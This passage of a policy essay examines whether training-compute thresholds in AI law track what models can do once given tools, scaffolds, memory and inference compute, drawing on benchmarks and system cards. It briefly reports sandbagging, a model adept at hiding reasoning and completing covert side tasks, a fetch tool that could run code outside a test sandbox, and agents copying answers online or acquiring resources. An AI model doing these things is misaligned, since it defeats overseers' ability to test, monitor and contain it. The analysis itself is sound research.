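Each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a model below the line may be able to do what only models above it could do a few years earlier. Nobody knows quite how fast this happens. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a median of about 10, from comparisons that range from 2 to 400, and describes the method as quite unreliable. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and depends partly on subjective weights. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works.)

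How quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated depends heavily on how fast compute requirements fall. If an ability needs 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, 10^25 will be enough after about two years. With a yearly factor of 10 it takes one year, and with a factor of 60 about seven months.

Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold should pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models, not cover every model with a certain ability. Companies with the most compute can use the more efficient methods too, and so far the industry has tended to put the savings into larger models. The biggest training runs should therefore still produce the newest abilities, which are the ones regulators know least about. Erben and colleagues admit that the link between pre-training and ability has weakened, partly because of reasoning models such as o1.

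*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers some support for this reply. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain over ten years at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year, but much of that gain seems to depend on scale. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, it could be as little as 20 times. Better methods may therefore be most useful to those who already have a lot of compute. But the model in case A took 400 million times as much compute as that small run, so the finding offers little reassurance about models just below the threshold.

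The reply works best if the main worry is abilities that nobody has seen before. It works less well for an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, because that ability is no safer in a model that was cheap to train. In that case, the defence has to rely on a head start, in which officials study the first models with the ability and society has some time to prepare before it spreads. That time may be short. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. This gap measures how fast abilities spread, but only indirectly how fast training gets cheaper, because some open-weight models may also have taken a great deal of compute to train.

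Barnett says a threshold ultimately depends on advanced models needing large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and on models below the threshold staying harmless. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. He is discussing a ban on large training runs, which has to stop nearly everyone, whereas a reporting rule can still be useful if it misses some models.

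### Small models made from large ones

Distilling a small model from a large one is a harder problem, because a company can do it deliberately to stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler consider thresholds difficult to evade, since a developer using the same methods with less compute gets a less capable model. That is true of training from scratch. But *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's 2026 article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, lists several ways to derive a smaller model from one that is already capable. Besides distillation, they include pruning, which removes parts of the network, and quantization, which stores the network's numbers less precisely.

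Somebody still has to train the larger model first. If that model was above the threshold, its developer should already have tested it. The results are a rough guide to what its smaller copies might do, but they don't show whether the safeguards carried over.

A law can also add some of the large model's compute to the small one's total. Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly contributes to a model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies, and they offer guidelines for distillation. A company can follow such a rule fairly easily when it makes both models, but a company that has collected a rival's answers over the internet may not know how much compute the rival used and has little reason to find out.

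Lawmakers have not always tried to close this gap. According to Maldonado, New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that part in March 2026. The reply to the distillation objection therefore works better as a proposal than as a defence of every threshold now in force. A regulator that can designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, can cover some of the models the threshold misses, if it notices them.

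### Too many models above the line

Maldonado also thinks the US threshold will soon cover too many models. She cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI's May 2025 report gives these figures for the start of each year, with wide ranges: about 10 to 80 models for 2027, and 61 to 528 for 2030, with a median of 235. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, had come out only three months before the report.

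Epoch AI's median projection assumes that the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and that someone builds a $200 billion cluster by 2030. A law could cover more models than projected, because Epoch AI includes only notable models, such as those that set a record or attract many citations, and counts a model and its later variants as one.

A regulator could probably read 200 notifications, but it couldn't examine 200 models closely. Heim and Koessler expected the threshold to change over time. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 has 11 new notable models above that level, which seems manageable, and its extreme scenarios have 3 and 56. By contrast, raising the EU threshold to 10^26, which Erben and colleagues also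 recommend, would probably cover more than their preferred ten to twenty models by the start of 2027.

However, raising the threshold makes the efficiency problem worse. A model could leave the strict tier because its competitors had grown, even if it was as dangerous as before. Lowering the threshold would keep that model in the tier, but would also bring in more and more start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma and think the right direction depends partly on whether society has learned to cope with the abilities in question, which a regulator can't determine from a count of operations.

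### A definition based on capabilities

Maldonado proposes that the US Congress replace the fixed number with a definition of frontier models written by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The definition would be based on the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The center would consult companies and update the definition regularly as the technology advanced. Privacy and discrimination would stay in separate laws about how people use AI.

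Classifying models by capability would deal with distillation well, because a small model that could do the same dangerous things as a large one would belong to the same class, however little compute was used to train it. It would also keep large but harmless models from attracting duties just because of their size. Maldonado points out that the EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, although it uses compute to decide when to presume that a model has them.

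But she wants a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a category that stays small, and these goals may conflict. If hundreds of models could eventually help someone cause mass casualties, a definition based on that ability would have to include all of them. Limiting the definition to the current frontier would keep the category small but leave most of those models out. Updating the text regularly doesn't settle whether the law is meant to cover every model with dangerous capabilities or only those at the frontier.

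Her proposal would also need tests, and someone would have to choose which models to test. That choice could still be based on compute, with the final legal class based on capabilities. Heim and Koessler recommend something close to this, so she disagrees with them less about the method than about what "frontier model" should mean in a statute.

### Two systems with the same model

A better measure of a model still wouldn't show what its users have connected to it. Heim and Koessler accept that many risks come from how people apply a model, and that compute thresholds usually make no sense for rules about applications. Ansari considers the thresholds necessary but insufficient, because they don't govern what happens to a model after training.

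Suppose the developer in case B sells access to its model to two customers. One uses it to draft letters, which an employee reads before sending. The other lets it pay suppliers overnight with nobody watching. Both customers use the same model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, so a regulator who knows only the model's class has no reason to check the second customer first.

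## How much tools add to what a model can do

Nobody disputes that tools can let a model take more kinds of action, as when the customer lets B pay suppliers overnight. Whether tools also make a model more competent is harder to settle. If most of an agent's skill comes from its tools, the agent in case A could be as dangerous as B with a fiftieth of the training compute, and Heim and Koessler would be wrong to expect stronger models to stay ahead of weaker ones. They made that forecast in 2024, and some measurements now exist to compare it with.

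### Information, calculation, action and borrowed skill

A web search gives a model information that its training data didn't contain, such as today's exchange rate. A code interpreter lets it calculate exactly. Both mainly add competence, because the system can correctly answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. A full browser also adds reach, because the system can use it to submit forms and make purchases. A payment service adds little besides reach.

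Action can still make a system more competent indirectly, because the system gets the results and can try again. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes an agent that another research group built from several copies of GPT-4 and some laboratory equipment. If told to synthesise ibuprofen, such an agent can search the web, work out a procedure, write code for a liquid-handling robot, interpret the experimental results and find faults in its own code. GPT-4 without the robot might have written the same first draft, but it would have had no test results to show that the draft was wrong.

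A tool can also be another model. In case A, the transcription model C lets a text model handle voice messages. How much ability a system gains this way depends entirely on which model it calls, and it can gain a great deal.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different tests are hard to compare. Ten percentage points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the tool. The calculation has four steps:

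1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C does on a test without the tool.
2. Measure how well the same model does with the tool.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the tool would need to match the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a browser raises the score of A's model on a test of factual questions from 40% to 55%, and a model without a browser would need five times the training compute to reach 55%. The gain is then 5. With the browser, A's model, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, performs on this test like a model trained with 2 × 10^25, which is twice the EU threshold and about what GPT-4 took. The training compute counted under the law stays at 4 × 10^24, because connecting a browser involves no training. Fine-tuning the model to use the browser well would hardly change the total.

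Most of the improvements in the study had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The study covered prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning as well as tools, and its numbers come from other papers rather than new experiments. A gain of 20 would exceed the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler recommend for future improvements, though a gain of 5 would fit within it. A would need a gain of 50 to match B.

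Multiplying A's compute by five and treating it as a bigger model from then on would be a mistake, because the gain from tools depends on the task. The developers of Toolformer, one of the systems in the survey, fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, at factual knowledge, mathematics and questions involving dates. It showed no significant improvement at translation, although it had a translator. As a multiple of training compute, the gain for one model with one set of tools therefore ranged from 1, which means no improvement, to more than 20.

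Extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. If a browser gives A a gain of 5 on factual questions, that doesn't show whether A can tell a real supplier from a fake one. High figures can also mislead, because if more training barely improves the score on a test, even a modest tool will seem to be worth a vast amount of compute. The survey includes an estimate of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, for a model that had extra training on scientific papers and took a majority vote among its answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of their figures implausibly high. Researchers also tend to report the tests on which their method does well.

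Compute-equivalent gain doesn't work for payments. A model with no tools can't pay an invoice, however much compute went into it, so there is no C′ to estimate. The measure can therefore describe how much better a tool makes a model at tasks it could already attempt, but not the new actions a tool makes possible.

The comparison is also a little unfair to large models, because only the smaller model gets help. In one of the survey's examples, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 at programming, although GPT-4 had taken perhaps ten times as much compute to train. GPT-3.5 had a scaffold that let it test its code and explore alternatives, using about 80 times as much inference compute, while GPT-4 had only a simple prompt. Nobody would use GPT-4 that way for serious programming, and in case B, model B keeps its tools. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from these improvements.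 The smaller versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all.

### Giving weak and strong models the same tools

A fairer test gives every model the same tools. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong, includes such a test. It tested six models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, under three conditions: with no tools, with basic tools (mainly search and a code interpreter), and with those tools plus the ability to call other models, including GPT-5. The number in most of the model names is the number of parameters in billions.

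| Model in charge | No tools | Basic tools | Basic tools and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 4.7% | 30.6% |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 3.6% | 6.8% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8% | 4.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2% | 14.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 23.4% | 35.1% | 21.2% |

Basic tools did not help the weakest models catch up. GPT-5 gained almost 12 points and Qwen3-8B gained 1.5, so the gap between them grew from 20 points to 30. The top three models stayed in the same order. Qwen3-235B with tools scored higher than Claude Opus 4.1 without them (14.0% against 11.7%), but Opus scored higher when both had tools. This is roughly what Heim and Koessler predicted, and it suggests that many stories about small models beating large ones depend on comparing a small model that has help with a large one that doesn't.

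The order was less stable on the other two tests. On FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts, Llama-3.3-70B gained ten points from basic tools and narrowly passed the much larger Qwen3-235B. In the third test, τ²-Bench, models deal with customers by looking things up and making changes in a database, which requires tools. Qwen3-8B scored 40.7%, more than twice Llama-3.3-70B's score and only about five points behind Claude Opus 4.1, so a small model can evidently be better at calling tools than a larger one. GPT-5 was still far ahead with 77.7%.

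The number of parameters is only a rough guide to training compute, and all these models are from 2024 and 2025. Still, the pattern fits fairly well with using a threshold as a first filter. When models have the same basic tools, a very large difference in size still tends to show in what they can do, while a twofold or threefold difference may not. A and B differ by a factor of fifty in training compute, but a model just below a threshold and one just above it may be impossible to tell apart once both have a browser.

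### When the tool is a stronger model

The last column of the table, where the models could call other models, is much stronger evidence against the thresholds. Qwen3-8B rose from 4.7% to 30.6%, while GPT-5 fell to 21.2%. This was partly because GPT-5 passed most of its work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker version of itself, while Qwen3-8B kept calling GPT-5.

Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to do this well. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards good attempts. Here the rule rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about tools. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly more than GPT-5 with basic tools. It cost about 9 cents a question, compared with 30 for GPT-5, because it sent only some of the work to expensive models. On τ²-Bench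 it beat GPT-5 by 2.5 points while calling GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps.

A further experiment in the same paper shows that much of the system's skill came from the models Orchestrator-8B could call, which had much more knowledge than it did. Su and colleagues kept the search and code tools but replaced those models with a weaker set, which included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. The score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, and on τ²-Bench from 80.2% to 48.8%. Orchestrator-8B still did better than any of the other models used to direct the new set, so its training had improved its ability to delegate.

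The firm in case A could try the same thing by adding B as a fifth tool. A would read the inbox and make the payments, and send anything difficult to B. The system would then be about as competent as B on many tasks, but a regulator who examined only A would find 4 × 10^24 operations. The thresholds would still partly work, because B is above them and its developer has to meet whatever duties apply. However, B's developer would see separate questions with most of the context missing, much as the developer does in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example.

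If the firm could combine only models below the threshold, it could not use B's skill. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about hundreds of small models working in parallel concerns that case, which the experiment doesn't test.

### Scaffolds, memory and ARC-AGI-3

A model always uses its tools through a scaffold, and the same model can get quite different results with different scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Narayanan, a critic of model-based rules, is a co-author. On a web browsing test, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct, so the choice of scaffold can unintentionally favour one company. Cost varied even more. One combination of model and scaffold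 cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

In the same project, Kapoor and colleagues built a generalist scaffold, with the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every task, and used it for reproducing the results of research papers, fixing software and serving airline customers. As the scaffold stayed the same, the models must have supplied most of what the three jobs required. Scaffolds designed for a particular job did better than the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons at reproducing research and 11 of 12 at fixing software. So the specialized tools and prompts mostly improved agents' performance at particular jobs and did little to widen the range of jobs they could do.

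Agents that had a tool also did not always use it properly. On two of the benchmarks, nearly every completed run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent got the right answer. Agents that recovered from a mistake midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Knowing what to do when the payment service returns an error is part of an agent's competence, and access to the service does not provide that knowledge.

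In eight cases on a web research test, agents found the official answers online instead of doing the research, so the browser raised their scores without making them better at research. Accuracy scores also don't measure how much damage a failure would do. An agent that gives up and one that leaks a customer's credit card details both score zero. In the flight-booking tests, some agents paid with the wrong card.

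A more recent benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, lets researchers track the effects of better models and better software separately. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as a set of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out even what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score compares the number of moves with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so a model that needs ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% for that level. At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize gave the models no tools, though it couldn't rule out that a company's own servers supplied some.

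Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the games, then tried these scaffolds on games the researchers hadn't seen. One scaffold, in which the model writes and runs code, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. As with compute-equivalent gain, how much a tool helps can depend heavily on the task.

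The models then improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model keep notes between moves but adds no other help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the same model scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

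The gap of about thirty points between the setups comes from better memory, not from a browser or a code interpreter. The adapted software keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again from its notes. A regulator who lists each system's tools would see no difference between the two setups.

The Next Web's headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right ("harness" is another word for a scaffold). On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra was already more than 60 points ahead of every model tested in March, and that part of the improvement can't have come from OpenAI's adapted software.

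Software can, however, change which of two strong models scores higher. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% on ARC Prize's benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then claimed to have beaten Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol by keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its context. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize answered that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, and lawmakers who wanted to classify models by their test scores would have to choose between them.

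ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra with a sandbox where it could run code. The model used this one general-purpose tool to write its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. A weaker model with the same sandbox would also have had to think of those programs itself, which illustrates why stronger models often gain more from tools.

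Some evidence points the other way. In ARC Prize's competition for open-source systems, the team Tufa Labs won the first stage, which ended on June 30. Its entry runs Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, and plays by writing code. The team said that its progress came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the board, and that hand-designed tools made the entry worse. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December Tufa Labs had won the final competition with 72.56%. All the winning systems can run offline, so they can't have relied on GPT-6.

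That is slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard setup. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the competition uses a different set of hidden games and its entrants design their systems for this one test. The result doesn't show that the winning system is as good as GPT-6.2 Astra at anything else. But a criminal may also need a system that does only one task. A gang that spent months building a scaffold around a small model for invoice fraud might get results that nobody would predict from the model's general performance, and the model would still be just as far below the thresholds.

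### Inference compute

Most agents also use more inference compute than a chatbot does, because they run the model again after every tool call. A model can use the extra compute to write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or to produce many answers and pick one by a vote or by testing them.

AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, is a clear example of the second method. It generated a large number of candidate programs, threw out those that failed example tests, and submitted ten of the rest. Davidson and colleagues compared two versions of it. One had about 300 million parameters and generated a million candidates, and the other had 9 billion parameters and generated a thousand. The smaller version did better, although the larger one had taken about 100 times as much compute to train.

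Longer reasoning can also help, but it takes more compute. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier test in the same series. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%, according to the test's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). The extra compute roughly halved its mistakes.

But more reasoning doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared the same models with little or no reasoning and with a lot, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the extra reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. The model scored 96.7% with the adapted software and reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% on the standard setup with reasoning at the maximum. On the standard setup, the run with reasoning off cost nearly $50,000, against $26,000 at maximum effort, presumably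 because a model that thinks less before each move needs more moves.

Generating many answers works best when they are easy to check before use, as programs are. A payment agent can't pay the same invoice many times and keep the best result. It could use the extra compute to examine the invoice more carefully, or a fraudster could have it draft a thousand emails and choose the most convincing.

Training thresholds don't count any of this. Ansari compares the EU threshold, a US reporting rule that has since been revoked, and the UK's non-statutory approach, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the factor of 100 is the same as in the AlphaCode comparison.

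Adding inference to the legal total would not solve the problem. By a common estimate, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If A's model has 70 billion parameters, a long task of 100,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^16 operations. Repeating the task a thousand times takes 1.4 × 10^19, which is less than 1/250,000 of the training compute. A user can therefore multiply the inference compute for one task by a thousand without visibly changing the total. Counting all users' inference would give a large number, but it would mostly measure how popular the model is. A rule would have to cover how much compute a system may use on a single task. The model's developer can limit this when customers use its servers, but not when they have downloaded the model.

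### General models that call narrow ones

In ToolOrchestra, a small general model called larger ones. The opposite arrangement, in which a general model calls a specialist with one skill, may turn out to be more common. Suppose an ecologist has 2,000 hours of recordings from a restored marsh and wants to know which birds have come back. Neither a birdsong model nor a text-only general model could do this survey alone. The birdsong model can only recognise birds by their songs. The general model can't listen to the recordings, but it can write code to cut them into clips, send each clip to the birdsong model, set aside the doubtful identifications and draw a chart for each month.

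The narrow model still limits the result. If it confuses two kinds of warbler, the general model will probably repeat the mistake, since it has no other way to tell them apart by sound. A narrow model also doesn't help if the general model calls it badly or doesn't need it, which may be why Toolformer's translator made so little difference.

Finding the right specialist is getting easier. The tools in ToolOrchestra included models for mathematics and for programming, and Orchestrator-8B chose among them using short written descriptions. Su and colleagues had another language model write each description after looking at how the specialist handled ten sample tasks. When they swapped in unfamiliar models, Orchestrator-8B could work from the new descriptions without further training. (The scores don't show how much the specialists contributed, because GPT-5 was available in the same runs.)

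The general model also makes the narrow one easier to use. The ecologist might previously have needed a programmer to get anything out of the birdsong model, but now she only has to ask the general model a question. Her new tool is harmless, but a narrow model with a dangerous skill would become easier to use in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a capable agent paired with a weaker model with knowledge of biological weapons. Training compute is a poor indicator of such pairs, because the narrow model may need very little of it and connecting the two models needs none.

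## Whether testing a model shows what it could do with tools

If testers could find out before release what tools will add to a model, regulators could classify the model by what it does with a browser and a bank account instead of by what it does alone. That would resolve much of the critics' complaint. Testers can predict the effect of tools they know about fairly well, but they are much less able to predict the effect of other tools.

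### Affordances and three kinds of capability

A useful vocabulary for this problem comes from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which the London safety lab Apollo Research published in November 2023. They use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system has available, such as internet access. This is close to reach, and it includes tools, scaffolds and even the number of people who use the system. They then distinguish three kinds of capability:

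- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do if it had any affordances you like. A chatbot that its developer has put into storage still has them, although nobody can talk to it.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection can't browse in this sense.
- Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do with affordances it could get from where it is. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it can find an online calculator.

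In case A, the model can draft an email to a supplier but can't send it until the second firm connects the four tools. The agent can then send the email and pay the supplier. The tools have increased its contextual capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. They have probably also increased its reachable capabilities more than the firm intended. With a browser, an email address for confirmation messages and a means of payment, the agent could rent a server, or buy access to model B and send it the hard problems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly warns that cloud accounts could let a system allocate resources to itself or escalate its own privileges.

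Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a small real example. Anthropic was preparing a test in which the model could search the web and fetch pages. It found that if the fetching tool accepted any address, a model could also use it to run programs, by sending its own JavaScript through public web services that ran the code outside the test's sealed environment. Anthropic then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

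Taken literally, a model's absolute capabilities include what it can do with any tool, and model A could use model B as a tool. A's absolute capabilities would then include most of what B can do, as would those of any other model able to call B properly. A regulator needs a narrower concept, such as what a model can do with the tools people are likely to give it.

The line between capabilities and affordances is also hard to draw. Sharkey and colleagues count a system's standing instructions as part of the system, so changing them can change its absolute capabilities. A model with no hacking skills may pick some up from a manual included in its instructions. Connecting a tool often changes both affordances and capabilities, because the application gives the model access to the tool and also tells it how to use it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) instead counts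 a system's components and design as affordances, and running code or altering an agent's permissions as capabilities. By that paper's definitions, the firm in case A has given its agent new capabilities, while by Sharkey and colleagues' definitions it has added only affordances, apart from the effect of any new instructions. A law that used the word "capabilities" without defining it could mean either.

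Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, and more auditing as either its absolute capabilities or its affordances increase. This recommendation is sensible for a developer about to give its own model internet access, but if it applied to every firm that connects a tool, auditors would have more work than they could handle.

### What a failed test means

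Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability, but proving that an ability is missing is harder. Suppose A's model fails to break into a practice server. It may lack the skill, but the testers may also have written a poor prompt, left out a tool it needed or stopped too early. The model may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour can never conclusively show that a system lacks a capability.

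Elicitation means ruling out the other explanations for a model's failure. Sometimes trying again is enough. Anthropic reports results on Toolathlon, which tests agents on office work, online retail tasks and research with more than 600 tools. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 74.7% of individual attempts, but it completed 84.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. The second figure is more relevant to misuse by a criminal who can try three times.

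Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is harder to rule out. Anthropic found none when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. However, the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

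Sharkey and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually be able to look inside a model. If researchers could see that it contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it couldn't explain how to make a bioweapon. But in 2023, Sharkey and colleagues thought the methods were far too immature for this.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU has turned many of these ideas into commitments for developers in a code of practice. Signing it is voluntary, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, deals with dangerous abilities. The chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and it expressly covers models and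 not systems. Even so, a provider's assessment should take account of other software that people may build the model into, "as reasonably foreseeable".

Two of its lists cover sources of risk. Appendix 1.3.1 lists fourteen capabilities, including hacking, deceiving people, operating autonomously, planning far ahead and using tools. Appendix 1.3.3 lists affordances and other sources of risk, including access to tools (expressly including other AI models), computing power, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. So skill with a browser is a capability, and having a browser is an affordance. This is a good division because training contributes to the skill but doesn't supply the browser.

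The chapter treats versions with different tools as versions of the same model. A risk assessment generally has to cover the most advanced versions, those with the fewest safeguards, and those that are widely used, so a developer can't meet this requirement by testing only the model without tools.

Appendix 3.2 sets the standard for elicitation. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, for example by adjusting the tools, the scaffold and the inference compute, or by fine-tuning the model. There are two minimum requirements:

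1. Testers must be as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are studying. If the scenario is invoice fraud by an organised gang, they have to put in about as much effort as the gang would.
2. The test must match the expected use, with equivalent tools or scaffolds. Expected use includes systems that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes systems that already use similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't exclude a similar use of its own model.

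The developer in case B plans to connect its model to a payment service, so it would have to test the model with an equivalent service, presumably one that moves no real money. Even if the developer planned to sell only a chatbot, it would have to consider payment agents once it knew that other firms were building them on similar models.

The testers also need enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal might be mistaken for an inability. In most cases, outside evaluators must also run tests. When the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation and later improvements in the model. The chapter does not specify how large the margin should be.

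Tools matter less in that decision than in the tests. Developers normally have to sort risks into tiers that they define by the model's capabilities, and other measures are optional. A model with one payment account and the same model with ten thousand could easily fall in the same tier, because they are equally capable.

Some developers already rate their models by what the models can do with tools. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. This means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating still applies to the model itself, so a model's class can take tools into account without contradiction.

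The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported elicitation methods with Appendix 3.2. These methods include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and counting a weapons-related task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

### Claude with and without tools

Anthropic's document for Fable 5.1 shows how much tools can change a test's results. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Anthropic ran several tests twice, once without tools and once with a small environment for running code and a tool for cropping images.

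| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography, no tools | 42.6% | 36.6% | 29.6% |
| Chartography, tools | 86.2% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| BenchCAD, no tools | 0.437 | 0.376 | 0.366 |
| BenchCAD, tools | 0.843 | 0.675 | 0.821 |
| GDP.pdf, no tools | 85.4% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| GDP.pdf, tools | 85.1% | 87.1% | 85.5% |

Chartography consists of questions about specialised charts, such as contour maps and wind roses. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of a machine part and writes code to reproduce its shape. The score measures how well the two shapes overlap, with 1 as a perfect match. GDP.pdf is about long professional documents.

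Tools roughly doubled Fable 5.1's score on the first two tests and made no real difference on the third. They also added little on ArXivMath, a test of research-level mathematics, where Mythos 5.1 went from 91.33% to 93.88%, though it had less room to improve there. These effects would have been hard to predict from the scores without tools.

Tools also changed how models ranked on BenchCAD, where Fable 5 was very slightly ahead of Opus 5 without tools and well behind it with them. These are two strong models from one company, so the result is weak evidence about models as far apart as A and B. But a regulator who wants to rank similar models should test them with tools. None of the three tests measures a dangerous ability, though there is no obvious reason why hacking should be easier to predict than chart reading.

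Anthropic also compared scaffolds on ProgramBench, a test in which an agent gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. A team of five copies of Fable 5.1 took half as long as a single agent to score 60%, but used more computing. A lead agent that could start any number of helpers had the highest final score. The time saved could matter much more to someone trying to get through a network before its owner notices than to a software company.

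Even the format of the files can affect a score. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it the text of the documents. Fable 5, the version of the model with stricter safeguards, scored 57.9% when the software company Databricks gave it images of the pages. Anthropic warns that scores on this test depend heavily on the setup.

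### Tools that nobody tested

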